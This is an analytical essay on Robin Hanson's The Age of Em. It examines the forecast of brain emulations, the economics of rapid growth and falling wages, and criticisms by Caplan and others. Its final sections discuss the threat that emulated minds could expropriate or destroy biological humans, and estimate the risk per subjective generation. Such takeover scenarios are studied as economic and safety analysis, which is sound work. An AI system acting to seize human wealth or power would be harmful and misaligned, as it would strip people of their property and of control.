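# The transition from a human economy to an economy of brain emulations in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

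## What Hanson forecasts and what the forecast assumes

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asks what would happen if engineers learned to run copies of human brains on computers before they learned to write software as capable as a person. Hanson calls such a copy an em, short for brain emulation; other writers say "upload". He expects this to cause an economic transition on the scale of the farming and industrial revolutions. Within about five years, the world economy would go from running on human labor to running on em labor. Output, which now doubles roughly every fifteen years, would then double roughly every month. This era would last a year or two of calendar time, and Hanson does not try to forecast what comes after it.

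An em is a computer model of a particular human brain. To make one, technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to record each cell's type and connections, then model mathematically how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the models are good enough, the em would respond to inputs much as the original person would. Hanson said in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that an em with artificial eyes, ears and hands could talk with you and do the original's job. It would also remember the original's life, so someone would have to convince it that it was now the emulation. Hanson leaves aside whether an em would be conscious, since his economic argument requires only that it function.

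The whole scenario depends on being able to copy a brain this way without understanding how it thinks. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares the task to porting software. If you want to move a program from an old computer to a new one, you could study it, guess how it works and rewrite it from scratch, which is the approach AI research takes. Brain emulation is more like writing an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one so that you can move the program across without reading it. Neuroscientists have to understand single cells, much as someone writing an emulator has to understand the old machine's basic instructions, but they don't have to understand anything built on top of them.

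Because of this ignorance, operators can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but cannot take it apart to combine one person's musical ear with another's legal training. The analogy with computers is also imperfect. Computer designers document their instruction sets and keep the machine separate from the program. Evolution did neither, so nobody knows in advance which details of a cell matter to thought. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that a simulation would have to go down to the level of molecules and that the project is therefore infeasible.

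Hanson set out the core of the forecast long before the book, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. He argued that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers will match the brain's raw power well before anyone can program them to match its abilities. In the period between, it might be worthwhile to port the brain's software to computers. Copying these emulations would then cause a population explosion, and wages would fall. Hanson based his view of AI's difficulty on nine years of work in the field, and acknowledged in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed. The book came out in June 2016, and a revised paperback followed in June 2018 with four new sections and 18% more text.

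Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then applies standard results from one discipline after another to work out what follows. For the economics, he assumes competitive markets and little regulation. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) defends this as a reference point, because economists predict competitive markets better than anything else and because judging an intervention requires knowing what would happen without it. He also argued to io9 that if most governments were slow and cautious about ems, the em economy would grow in the few places that were not, and those places would soon dominate the world. The low-regulation baseline is thus partly a prediction that governments will fail to coordinate.

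Hanson also prefers to describe the em era after it has settled down, because people in the middle of a transition do not know where they are going and are harder to predict. The transition is therefore one of the less certain parts of his forecast. He puts the chance that the whole forecast proves accurate at less than one in a thousand, as Andy Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to judge him much more on what follows from the scenario than on how likely it is.

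### Three technologies and the order they arrive in

Ems need cheap, fast, highly parallel computers. They also need scans that record a whole brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a working model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Hanson thought all three plausible within roughly a century, with the timing depending mostly on how much of a cell's inner workings the model has to include. More detail takes longer to model and needs more computing.

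How the transition unfolds depends on which technology arrives last. Hanson distinguishes the cases by whether people anticipate the change and whether it starts with many participants or few.

If computers are the last required technology to be ready, people would see the transition coming. Laboratories would already have good scans and cell models, and could run an em slowly or at great expense. Anyone could estimate from the falling cost of computing when an em would become cheaper than a lawyer, and later than a clerk. Many firms could prepare, since anyone can buy the hardware. Ems would enter the best-paid jobs first and then spread to others.

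If scanning comes last, people still see the transition coming because they can track the speed and cost of scanning, as they can track the price of chips. But the first ems are copies of only a few people. Computing is already cheap, so the first successful scan can run fast and in great numbers almost at once. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argues that the first few people scanned gain experience and a track record that latecomers struggle to match if scanning a brain costs far more than copying the result, or if hardware is so cheap that even the earliest ems run fast. He imagines billions of copies of the first few dozen people filling almost every kind of job.

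Progress on cell models is hard to see from outside, because a slightly wrong model may produce a useless worker rather than a slightly worse one. Hanson's example is a model that mishandles the hormones that regulate emotion, which would probably produce an em that goes mad. The field could therefore improve its models for years with nothing to sell, then produce a competent worker after fixing a last few errors. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes a conversation in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this as a very sharp threshold in how well the emulation runs, and Hanson replied, "Exactly." If scanners and computers were already available, whoever crossed the threshold first could exploit it immediately, which would make the transition both unanticipated and narrow.

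A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggests that progress in emulation might be less smooth than technical progress usually is, because engineers would be taking a finished technology from evolution instead of building one in stages. It is like picking the lock on a vault of advanced machinery, where better lockpicks get you nothing until the door opens.

Delay makes the narrow cases more likely. Hanson argued in 1994 that if politics or bad luck held up scanning or cell modeling while computers kept improving, the eventual change would be more sudden and more unequal. This is also why he proposed speeding up cell modeling.

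### Why growth would be so fast

Hanson's first argument for rapid growth comes from history. He says the human economy has grown in three long, fairly steady stretches. Foragers doubled in number about every 250,000 years and farmers about every 1,000, while industrial output doubles about every 15. (Population can stand in for output in the first two eras because most people lived near subsistence.) Each change of era took less time than a single doubling of the old economy. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 67-fold with industry. If the next change raises today's rate by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

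Hanson often gives a shorter range. In a 2008 passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he projects a 60- to 250-fold speed-up and a doubling time of a week to a month. Those numbers imply a present doubling time of about five years, but the same passage gives fifteen. The inconsistency matters little because the book settles on one month, which falls within either range, but it does show how loose the estimate is.

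The five-year figure for the transition comes from the same passage. If the change were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable break from normal growth. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold, which is about twenty doublings, or one about every five weeks on average. If the change followed the farming revolution, the transition would be faster.

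Hanson uses standard growth theory to explain why ems would be the cause, since history alone does not. In that theory, output is Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where K is machines and buildings, L is labor, A is the state of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is one third, doubling K while L stays the same raises output by only about 26%. As Hanson puts it, a worker with a thousand machines produces little more than a worker with five hundred. Factories can make machines quickly but cannot make people, so rich economies have grown mainly by making better machines. With ems, factories could make workers too. Doubling K and L together would double Y, and the larger output could pay for the next doubling. Returns would not diminish until something else ran short, such as land, metals or energy.

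The speed of growth then depends on how fast factories can reproduce themselves and their workforce. Hanson bases his estimate on a small example, experimental 3D printers that could make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months. He thinks the ems' ability to think a thousand times faster than people adds little to growth, and he lists the contrary belief among the myths about growth.

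The printer is weak evidence for such a large claim. The half it cannot make includes the hardest parts to make, such as chips and motors, which come from factories with long supply chains.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, attacked both arguments on Econlib (2016). He called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and gave it a near-zero prior probability, meaning that one should treat it as almost certainly false before looking at any particular argument. On the factory argument, he answered that real economies contain hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning law alone might stop such growth, and scarce natural resources and good locations would also slow it. If ems were bad at some crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their own pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

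Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that one could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay both eras, but people eventually overcame them. The book describes what happens once the obstacles to ems have been overcome, and Hanson argued that a city or nation that could dominate the world by overcoming them would have every reason to do so. He suspected that Caplan would have been just as dismissive of manned flight in 1850.

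*The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on Caplan's blog Bet On It, points out that manned flight already existed in 1850, because balloons had carried people since the eighteenth century. Caplan's more serious answer was that doubling the economy every month would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He was willing to give ems a 1% chance of arriving within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling even if they did. Years later he bet on a related view. Under the terms of *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he owes $5,000 if AI changes the world economy drastically enough by the end of 2044.

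Three eras give only two jumps, and these differ in size by a factor of nearly four, so we can't learn much from them about the likely size of a third jump, or even whether there is a common process that would produce one. Growth within the industrial era has not been steady either. World output grew at about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and has lately grown at about 3%, so the doubling time has risen from twelve years to twenty-three. Hanson calls the extrapolation "admittedly only a weak clue".

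The historical record is still a clue, and it counts against odds of one in a million. As Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, growth rates have twice risen more than fiftyfold in less than one doubling time of the older economy. Caplan's rule, applied consistently, would have ruled out both increases. But the record gives no reason to favor a doubling time of a month over one of a year. It is also limited evidence that the em economy could overcome bottlenecks, since earlier societies had centuries to work around theirs and the em economy would have about five years. That leaves only the factory argument on bottlenecks, and Caplan's objection to it is strong, because if everything else can double in a month and power plants cannot, power plants will limit growth. A large acceleration seems plausible if ems ever become cheap, but the one-month figure is closer to a working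 assumption than a finding.

### Whether ems would come first

Ems matter to the economy only if human-like labor is still scarce when they appear, so Hanson assumes that AI software will be less than halfway to human-level abilities by then. He informally asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their own subfield had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the distance to human level, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level. If ems arrive within one century, AI would have covered between a quarter and half of the distance by then.

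Some readers accepted that ems would come first but thought AI would follow within hours, leaving no em era worth studying. Hanson answered in a post on Overcoming Bias that three centuries of AI progress at past rates corresponds to twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrive at the halfway point, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an em economy that doubles monthly. An em running at a thousand times human speed would live through centuries in that time. He also did not think that large numbers of em researchers would shorten the wait much, because fast ems cost proportionally more to run, most innovation happens outside formal research, and in some measured cases progress grows only with about the square root of the number of researchers.

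The arithmetic is fine, but it assumed centuries of slow progress, and the past decade's progress has been very fast. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Physical work has changed far less, and employers still pay much more for people than for machines that replace them, which is the measure of automation Hanson gave io9. So one can still argue about what counts as halfway. But in his 2012 talk Hanson guessed that about 80% of em work would be office work, where AI has advanced the most.

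Brain emulation has also advanced, though it started much further behind. Biologists have long had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but they still lack a model that reproduces everything the living worm does. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated that wiring using one simple electrical model for every neuron, and predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. The result is a success for wiring diagrams, but the simulation is far from an em because its neurons do not learn and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

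Computing looks like the smallest of the three problems. In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. A single AI data center chip now performs about that many simple operations per second, although the memory would take hundreds of such chips. More detailed models could need vastly more. But if his estimate is roughly right, computers will not be the last technology to arrive, and any em transition would be one of the two narrow kinds.

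In the *Overcoming Bias* post, Hanson firmly expected ems to come before human-level AI built by the usual methods, even if ems took many centuries. The date did not matter much to him. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he estimated that the next growth transition would come sometime in the next few centuries, last roughly a decade and leave an economy that doubles every few months or faster. On present evidence, AI is much more likely to come first. It already does a good deal of the work that Hanson had reserved for ems, while no one has yet scanned a whole human brain in the detail an em would require.

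If so, some parts of the forecast hold up better than others. In the 2012 talk, Hanson derives rapid growth and falling wages from robots in general, meaning any machine that a factory can make and that can replace most workers. He brings in emulation only afterwards, so those two conclusions would apply to AI as well. His account of who gets copied, and of why ems might leave biological humans their property, depends on workers who remember human lives and have human motives, which emulation provides.

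## From the first scanned minds to the fall in wages

The first scans would probably destroy the volunteer's brain, because technicians would have to take it apart to record it. Whoever paid for the scan would want a return. In his summary of the book's chapter on labor, Hanson expects the first ems to come from people at the peak of their careers. Such people could earn from their first day as ems, and employers would already know what they can do. Later scans would favor the young, who learn better and would have more useful years left, since Hanson expects an em's mind to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience.

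In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that many of the first ems might instead be cryonics patients, people who arranged to be frozen after death in the hope of revival. Permission to dissect and experiment on their brains might be easier to get. They seem more useful for developing the technology than for earning money with it, since their skills would be out of date.

At this stage biological humans would decide whose brain to copy. Bryan Caplan notes on Econlib (2016) that they could choose docile personalities, which is part of his case that ems would be slaves.

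The first people scanned could quickly build a lead. An em running at a thousand times human speed would gain about nineteen years of experience in a calendar week, so a rival who entered a week later would start half a career behind. But such fast ems would also age past their useful careers within months, which could end their lead. In 1994 Hanson proposed storing copies of an em while its mind is still flexible and training those copies for new work. A clan, his word for all the copies of one original human, could then outlast any of its members. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, and in *Variations*, a late chapter of the book, he expects the top few to slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital.

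Cities would compete for a similar advantage. Ems work best close together, since signals take time to travel and fast minds notice the delay. If the em economy doubled every month, a city that started three months before its rival would be eight times as large, and would stay that far ahead if both grew at the same rate. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson speculates that the first em city might be in Norway.

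### The contract lawyer

In a 1994 essay, Hanson explains the fall in wages through the decisions of one em, a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough as a lawyer to cover some minimum standard of living.

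If lawyers earn well above the original lawyer's minimum, her copy can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lender could be the original lawyer or an outside investor who shares the risk. Once the first copy has found work, the same reasoning applies to the next. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage a little, and she stops making copies when the wage reaches her minimum.

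But another em lawyer may have a lower minimum and will keep making copies after she has stopped. The wage therefore falls to about the lowest that any capable em lawyer will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work, even though there are now more contract lawyers than ever. A large share of these are copies of one person. Hanson adds in a footnote that wages fall this way only if there are enough willing ems that they can't conspire to keep wages up.

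Ems could also enter trades that no em has practiced. If the wage in a trade exceeds an em's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, an investor can lend a copy the money to learn it. Only one copy has to train, because later copies start with the skill. As with software, the first copy is expensive and the rest cost little.

Copying favors capable people who are willing to work for subsistence wages. Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive ems would accept such wages today. But those few would make most of the copies, and investors would seek them out, because borrowers who need little for themselves are the most likely to repay their loans. Soon most ems would descend from capable people who value life even when it is hard. The wage is low per unit of work produced, so an em could accept it by working unusually fast or by living on little.

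Several things would slow the process at first. Early ems would have crude bodies or none, so Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. An em could read the textbooks for a job very quickly, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and at first nearly all of an em's colleagues would be biological humans. Factories and offices would run at human pace, so there would be little reason to pay for a faster mind. Copies of one person may think too much alike for creative work. These obstacles would weaken as ems came to work mostly with other ems and could set their own pace.

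### Diminishing returns and free entry

Two economic arguments lead from cheap copies to low wages. One relies on diminishing returns. This example uses the standard production function again, this time with Y = A·L^0.6·K^0.4. In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, which here is 0.6·A·(K/L)^0.4. If ems multiply the labor supply by 100 while technology and capital stay the same, output rises about 16-fold and the wage falls to about 16% of its old level, because each worker has a hundredth of the equipment. If factories also multiply the equipment by 100, K/L returns to its old value and the wage doesn't fall.

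This is awkward for Hanson, whose growth forecast has factories making machines as fast as they make workers.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works through the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He thinks capital might lag behind labor for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge job. In the long run he expects land and energy to be the constraint, since investment can't produce more land. The fall in wages then depends on how much land matters to production. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function and the exponents sum to one, multiplying both labor and capital by 100 lowers the wage by about 37%, and multiplying both by a million lowers it to a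 quarter of its original level. Barnett thinks better technology might offset declines of that size for many years. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

The other argument is free entry, the economists' idea that profits attract competitors until the profits disappear. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone gains by making another. Hanson told io9 that the wage for a job falls until it equals the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs $10 million and 100,000 copies share it, training adds $100 to the cost of each.

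To illustrate free entry with invented numbers, suppose a human worker earns $60,000 a year and needs $20,000 to live, while an em that does the same work costs $5,000 a year to run. The first em has $55,000 left each year to repay its loan, so investors pay for more ems, and competition lowers the wage. At $20,000, a human with no other income can barely get by, but an em still clears $15,000, so copying continues until the wage is near $5,000. If an em cost $30,000 to run, copying would stop when the wage reached that level, and humans could still live on their wages. Hanson says in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that ems come to dominate the economy once renting one costs substantially less than human subsistence wages.

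Free entry requires at least two good candidates for every kind of job, which is why the book sets its threshold at about 1,000 scanned humans and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. By the time engineers reach it, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em, or below $20,000 in the invented example. A reader asked whether so few originals could staff a whole economy. Hanson answered in the comments on his post *Age of Em Criticism* that most product markets have only a few suppliers, and that a thousand people times a thousand ways to train and tweak them should be plenty.

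Hanson calls the result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For an em, subsistence means hardware, energy and cooling, so a low wage need not involve hunger or pain. Most rewards for talent would also disappear, because a brilliant em costs no more to copy than an ordinary one, according to a passage from the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Firms that now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

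Free entry lowers wages even under constant returns, because investors have no reason to keep the ratio of machines to workers (K/L) fixed. They build whichever earns more. In the production function above, K/L has to fall about 500-fold for the wage to fall from $60,000 to $5,000. Machines would then be so scarce relative to workers that each would earn about 42 times its former return. Ems run on machines too, so investors would demand the same return on em hardware, which would raise the cost of running an em. The $5,000 therefore has to be the running cost after the ems have arrived, which could be far higher than the cost when the first em arrived.

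In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell makes a more general version of this point. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's work, power plant owners can charge a great deal for it. This weakens the common argument that nobody will hire people at a decent wage if a robot can do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell finds that under constant returns, full automation can raise or lower wages, depending on how much capital a robot takes compared with ordinary equipment. Wages reliably fall if robots substitute perfectly for people and returns also decrease, for instance because natural resources are limited.

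Free entry thus ties the wage to the cost of running an em, but it does not determine how low that cost falls. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for AGI, where wages converge on the opportunity cost of the computing resources required, or what those resources could earn in their best alternative use. Hanson's case for a very low wage depends on computers continuing to get cheaper.

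### Growth models in which wages rise and then fall

*Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson 2001) makes that assumption explicit in a formal model. It adds machine workers to a standard growth model and assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. While computers are expensive, people do nearly all the work, computers make them more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough for machine workers to be profitable, investors buy machine workers until a dollar spent on one earns the same as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall in proportion to computer prices. After ten years at that rate, wages would be about 3% of what they were when the fall began.

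Hanson holds interest rates constant in this model, but notes that wages would fall with computer prices unless interest rates rose very rapidly. A single large jump, like the one implied by the 42-fold rise in returns, would delay the fall but not prevent it. Wages would hold only if computer prices stopped falling or interest rates kept climbing.

He also allows for customers who want a service from a real human. If demand for such services keeps labor's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, human wages rise with the economy even after machines can do everything else. Growth is slower, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. This is the clearest way for human wages to survive, but it would help only people whose customers care that they are biological.

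The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find a similar rise and fall in wages by a different route in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Their model divides all work into small tasks, and machines take over the simplest first. With a fixed stock of capital, early automation raises wages because people can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, which become more valuable. Later automation lowers wages as people crowd into the few tasks left. In one illustration, where capital is ten times as abundant as labor and the tasks depend heavily on one another, wages climb until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, then drop by about 85%.

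Rapid capital accumulation can postpone the fall in wages, since people doing the remaining tasks have more equipment to work with. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. Trammell disputes how low they would go, arguing that the level Korinek and Suh calculate depends on an arbitrary choice about how to approach perfect substitution. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for that choice.

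With ems, the rise could be brief and uneven. An em that can do one desk job can learn most others, so ems would take over office work almost at once. Physical jobs would follow as robot bodies improved. Until then, a human programmer might lose her job while a human janitor got a raise, because cheap programming raises the value of work that ems can't yet do.

*What about the horses*, a reply to Barnett, objects that people and AIs are not perfect substitutes, so growth in capital and technology can keep raising what people produce. This objection is reasonable for AI, whose strengths differ from ours, but weaker for ems, which have the same strengths and weaknesses as the people they replace. As Barnett points out, comparative advantage implies that people can still gain from working and trading, but their pay could be too low to buy food.

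Hanson also expects wages to make up a larger share of world income even as each worker earns less, which is possible because there will be far more workers. Suppose a million people earn $60,000 each in an economy that produces $100 billion, so wages make up 60% of income. Later, a billion ems earn $5,000 each and output is $6.25 trillion. The wage has fallen by more than 90%, but wages now make up 80% of income. This could not happen under the production function used above, which fixes labor's share at 60%. For the share to rise, firms must switch from equipment to labor as labor gets cheaper. Hanson expects them to do this, with low-wage ems using fewer computer tools than people do.

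Trammell writes that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly reduces labor's share of income. His account differs from Hanson's mostly in bookkeeping, since he counts robots as capital and Hanson counts ems as workers. Either way, biological humans would earn very little of total income from work, and most of what ems earned would go to the owners of their hardware, so human living standards would depend on what people owned.

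### Whether ems could keep wages up

Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer who reviewed the book, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. In Overcoming Bias' *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, Hanson replied that if ems broke the taboo as often as teenagers do, wages would still fall. He later added that taboos on having children did not keep productivity per worker high for most of history before industry. Hanson's first reply is convincing because one em willing to copy itself can supply any number of workers. A taboo could still matter if the willing ems were less able. If they did half as much work for the same $5,000, an employer would need two of them to replace one more able em who was reluctant to copy itself, and that em could then charge up to $10,000.

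The economist Peter St Onge thought em wages would be ten billion times subsistence because ems would cost so little to run. Hanson replied that St Onge could not imagine very low marginal productivity. A more direct answer is that, with free entry, lower running costs give investors more reason to make copies. Wages that far above cost could last only if something stopped people from making more ems.

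Clans might try to stop wages from falling by limiting their own copies. In *Boost For Being Best*, an Overcoming Bias post drafted for the revised book, Hanson calculates how much they could gain. A clan that negotiates as a unit can charge for its lead over the next best clan. If the best workers come from ten billion people whose productivity varies as wages do today, the best is a little over 3% more productive than the second and 5% more than the third. The best clan could take its lead over the second as about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. If the best two clans colluded fully, they could take 30 and 10 minutes respectively.

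A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that a clan could keep even this margin, because an em facing deletion would rather work for less than its clan demands, and a single defector could be copied until the margin was gone. Hanson replied that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing, and in return they sign contracts to hand over part of their wages. He added that clans that don't enforce these contracts can't recover their costs and go bankrupt.

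That explains why clans would need the contracts, but not how they would punish a copy with nothing to lose. Employers who need a trustworthy worker might refuse to hire a defector, and courts might shut down unauthorized copies, though both depend on institutions that Hanson has to assume. The dispute matters less for wages in general than it seems, because even a clan with perfect discipline has to compete with other clans. Holding wages far above cost would therefore take agreement among many clans.

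In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey asked how near "near subsistence" is, since wages 50% above subsistence would give ems a very different life from wages 1% above it. He read the book as hinting at 50%. A reply under the review, apparently Hanson's, guesses that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals. In *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, Hanson said he had left the figure out because he had little basis for one. In the United States, the most productive tenth of producers are now about twice as productive as the least productive tenth. Hanson guessed that the ratio among ems would be only 1.1 to 1.2, which might leave a typical em about two hours a day to spend as it likes.

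These guesses are much closer to running cost than the book's factor of four. That factor describes wages when only about a thousand people have become ems, and it may leave room for competition to intensify. In the invented example, a wage 10% above running cost is $5,500 a year, and a wage 50% above it is $7,500. The difference matters a great deal to an em, but neither wage would support a biological human who needs $20,000.

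## What biological humans would keep and what could threaten them

With wages that low, Hanson expects all biological humans to retire soon after cheap ems arrive, but he thinks their retirement could be comfortable. They start out owning almost everything the em economy grows from, and Hanson told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer. If $10,000 grew along with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $41 million after a year.

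Biological humans' share of the world's wealth would shrink even as they grew richer, because people spend part of their returns and ems who own capital may reinvest more. Suppose biological humans begin with 90% of the world's capital, and their wealth doubles every 35 days while total wealth doubles every 30. After a year they would be nearly 1,400 times richer but own only 27% of the total. After two years they would own 8%.

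In 1994 Hanson told readers who didn't want to be copied many times to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Caplan objects on Econlib that people who own most of an economy are in charge of it, even if they do none of the work. In this example, humans would own most of the economy for about six months.

The $41 million also overstates what a retiree could buy. In a comment under Caplan's review, Hanson says that an economy of poor ems mostly produces what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. A retiree could afford a huge amount of computing, but factories can't produce more good land, such as beaches, and its price would probably rise with the economy.

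### Who would have enough to live on

The savings a retiree needs depend on how fast the economy is growing when wages fall. Suppose a retiree spends $20,000 a year, prices stay the same and investments grow as fast as the economy. At today's fifteen-year doubling time, the retiree needs about $430,000 to live off the returns. That falls to about $29,000 if the economy doubles every year and $2,400 if it doubles every month.

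The hardest time would therefore be early in the transition, when ems have taken many office jobs but growth has barely sped up. In Hanson's sketch, the economy takes about three years to start doubling annually. A programmer who loses her job in the first year can't live on $2,400 until then. Returns on investment might rise before output does, since ems would make machines scarce relative to workers, but that would help only people who already own assets.

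The calculation also assumes that every retiree earns the average return. In a 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that this would require most people to hold a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and a large part of em wages to go to repaying those loans. He worried that tax laws encourage people to put their savings into a house. He also thought people might choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

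Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even careful savers could own a bit of everything. Nobody today can buy an index of all startups, or even of all the tech startups in Silicon Valley. A pension fund might own some of them, but through a long chain of middlemen who each take a cut. Firms in a boom can also grow large without much outside money, so outsiders may never get a chance to invest. Em firms would be less likely to grow this way because they would need a lot of hardware, although a profitable firm could rent the hardware.

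In *Fuller on Age of Em*, a reply to the sociologist Steve Fuller, Hanson expects ownership of capital to be very unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that once capital can truly replace labor, almost everything will eventually go to people who were rich at the transition, saved the most and invested for the long run. He thinks only a steep global tax on capital could prevent this, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

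People who own nothing but their ability to work would lose their income and depend on insurance, taxes or charity. Supporting them could soon be cheap. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that after 16 doublings, 1% of American billionaires' wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take sixteen months in an economy that doubles monthly, but a family without savings couldn't wait that long, and the billionaires would still have to agree to pay.

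### Why ems might leave human property alone

Hanson's main argument that biological humans could keep their property is an analogy with retirees today. Workers could take what retirees own but don't, partly because this would destabilize the courts, banks and governments that protect workers' own property, and partly because they have parents and friends who are retired. Ems would have similar reasons not to take humans' property if they relied on the same institutions as humans and knew many humans personally.

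Hanson expects an em to work for about a century, as the em experiences it, and then retire to a slower and cheaper speed. If courts let fast workers confiscate the savings of slow humans, retired ems could lose their savings next.

In 1994 Hanson made a similar argument about height. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated, but someone might then kill all the blond people next week, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. He wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or slaves and their masters.

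But in The Age of Em, most biological humans would live far from the em cities. The difference in speed would separate the two groups further, since a one-minute pause by a human would feel like almost 17 hours to an em running a thousand times faster. Humans and ems could use the same bank, but it would be hard for them to be friends, so the argument from shared institutions seems stronger than the argument from social ties.

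Hanson's own account of history is less encouraging. In a 2008 debate with Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, Hanson said that the few groups that adopted farming or industry "won so big that others were eventually converted or displaced." Most biological humans could not usefully convert by becoming ems, because copies of only a few of them would be in demand.

Sharing a legal system with ems may still help biological humans keep their property. Farmers who took land from foragers rarely shared courts with them. English landowners mostly kept their estates during the Industrial Revolution, and some got rich from the coal underneath. But they also dominated Parliament, and it isn't clear how long biological humans would have that kind of power over ems.

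Shulman argued that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved the murder and expropriation of an unusually prosperous minority. Even if that is right, we would still need to know how often prosperous minorities suffer this fate. He also argued that ems could ruin biological humans without violence. If ems divided wealth equally, as many modern societies partly do, each human would receive about as much as each em, which could be enough to run an em but not to feed a person.

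### Subjective time and the risk of seizure

Caplan thinks that even a small risk of ems seizing human property would quickly become a large one, because ems live so fast. On Econlib, he calculates that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year is around 40%. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. Hanson's typical em, a kilo-em, runs at a thousand times human speed, which allows only about forty generations of 25 years in a calendar year. At that rate the risk would be about 18% a year, which is still very high.

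Even with a smaller risk, the result depends heavily on how time is measured. Suppose the chance of a seizure is 0.1% a year and the em era lasts two calendar years. If risk follows the calendar, the chance of no seizure is 0.999^2, or 99.8%. If it follows the 2,000 years a kilo-em would experience, the chance is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. Risk might also follow economic change. An economy that doubles monthly would double 24 times in two years. That would take 360 years at today's pace, so the chance of no seizure would be about 70%.

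Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had taken him to offer more reassurance than he could give. Hanson had called a peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope" and had said he could predict little about what would follow the em era, even if humans survived it. Caplan answered that his own argument implied human extinction was likely during the em era, about a year in, and asked what was wrong with it. When Hanson later listed Caplan's main points in *Caplan Debate Status*, he left out this argument.

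The risk that ems would take humans' wealth seems better measured in the time ems experience than in calendar time. Alliances and grudges among ems would develop at em speed, and if ems ran the banks, they could take most human wealth by changing the records. Physical limits matter more for the risk that ems would kill humans, because building weapons and moving robots takes physical time, however fast the planners think.

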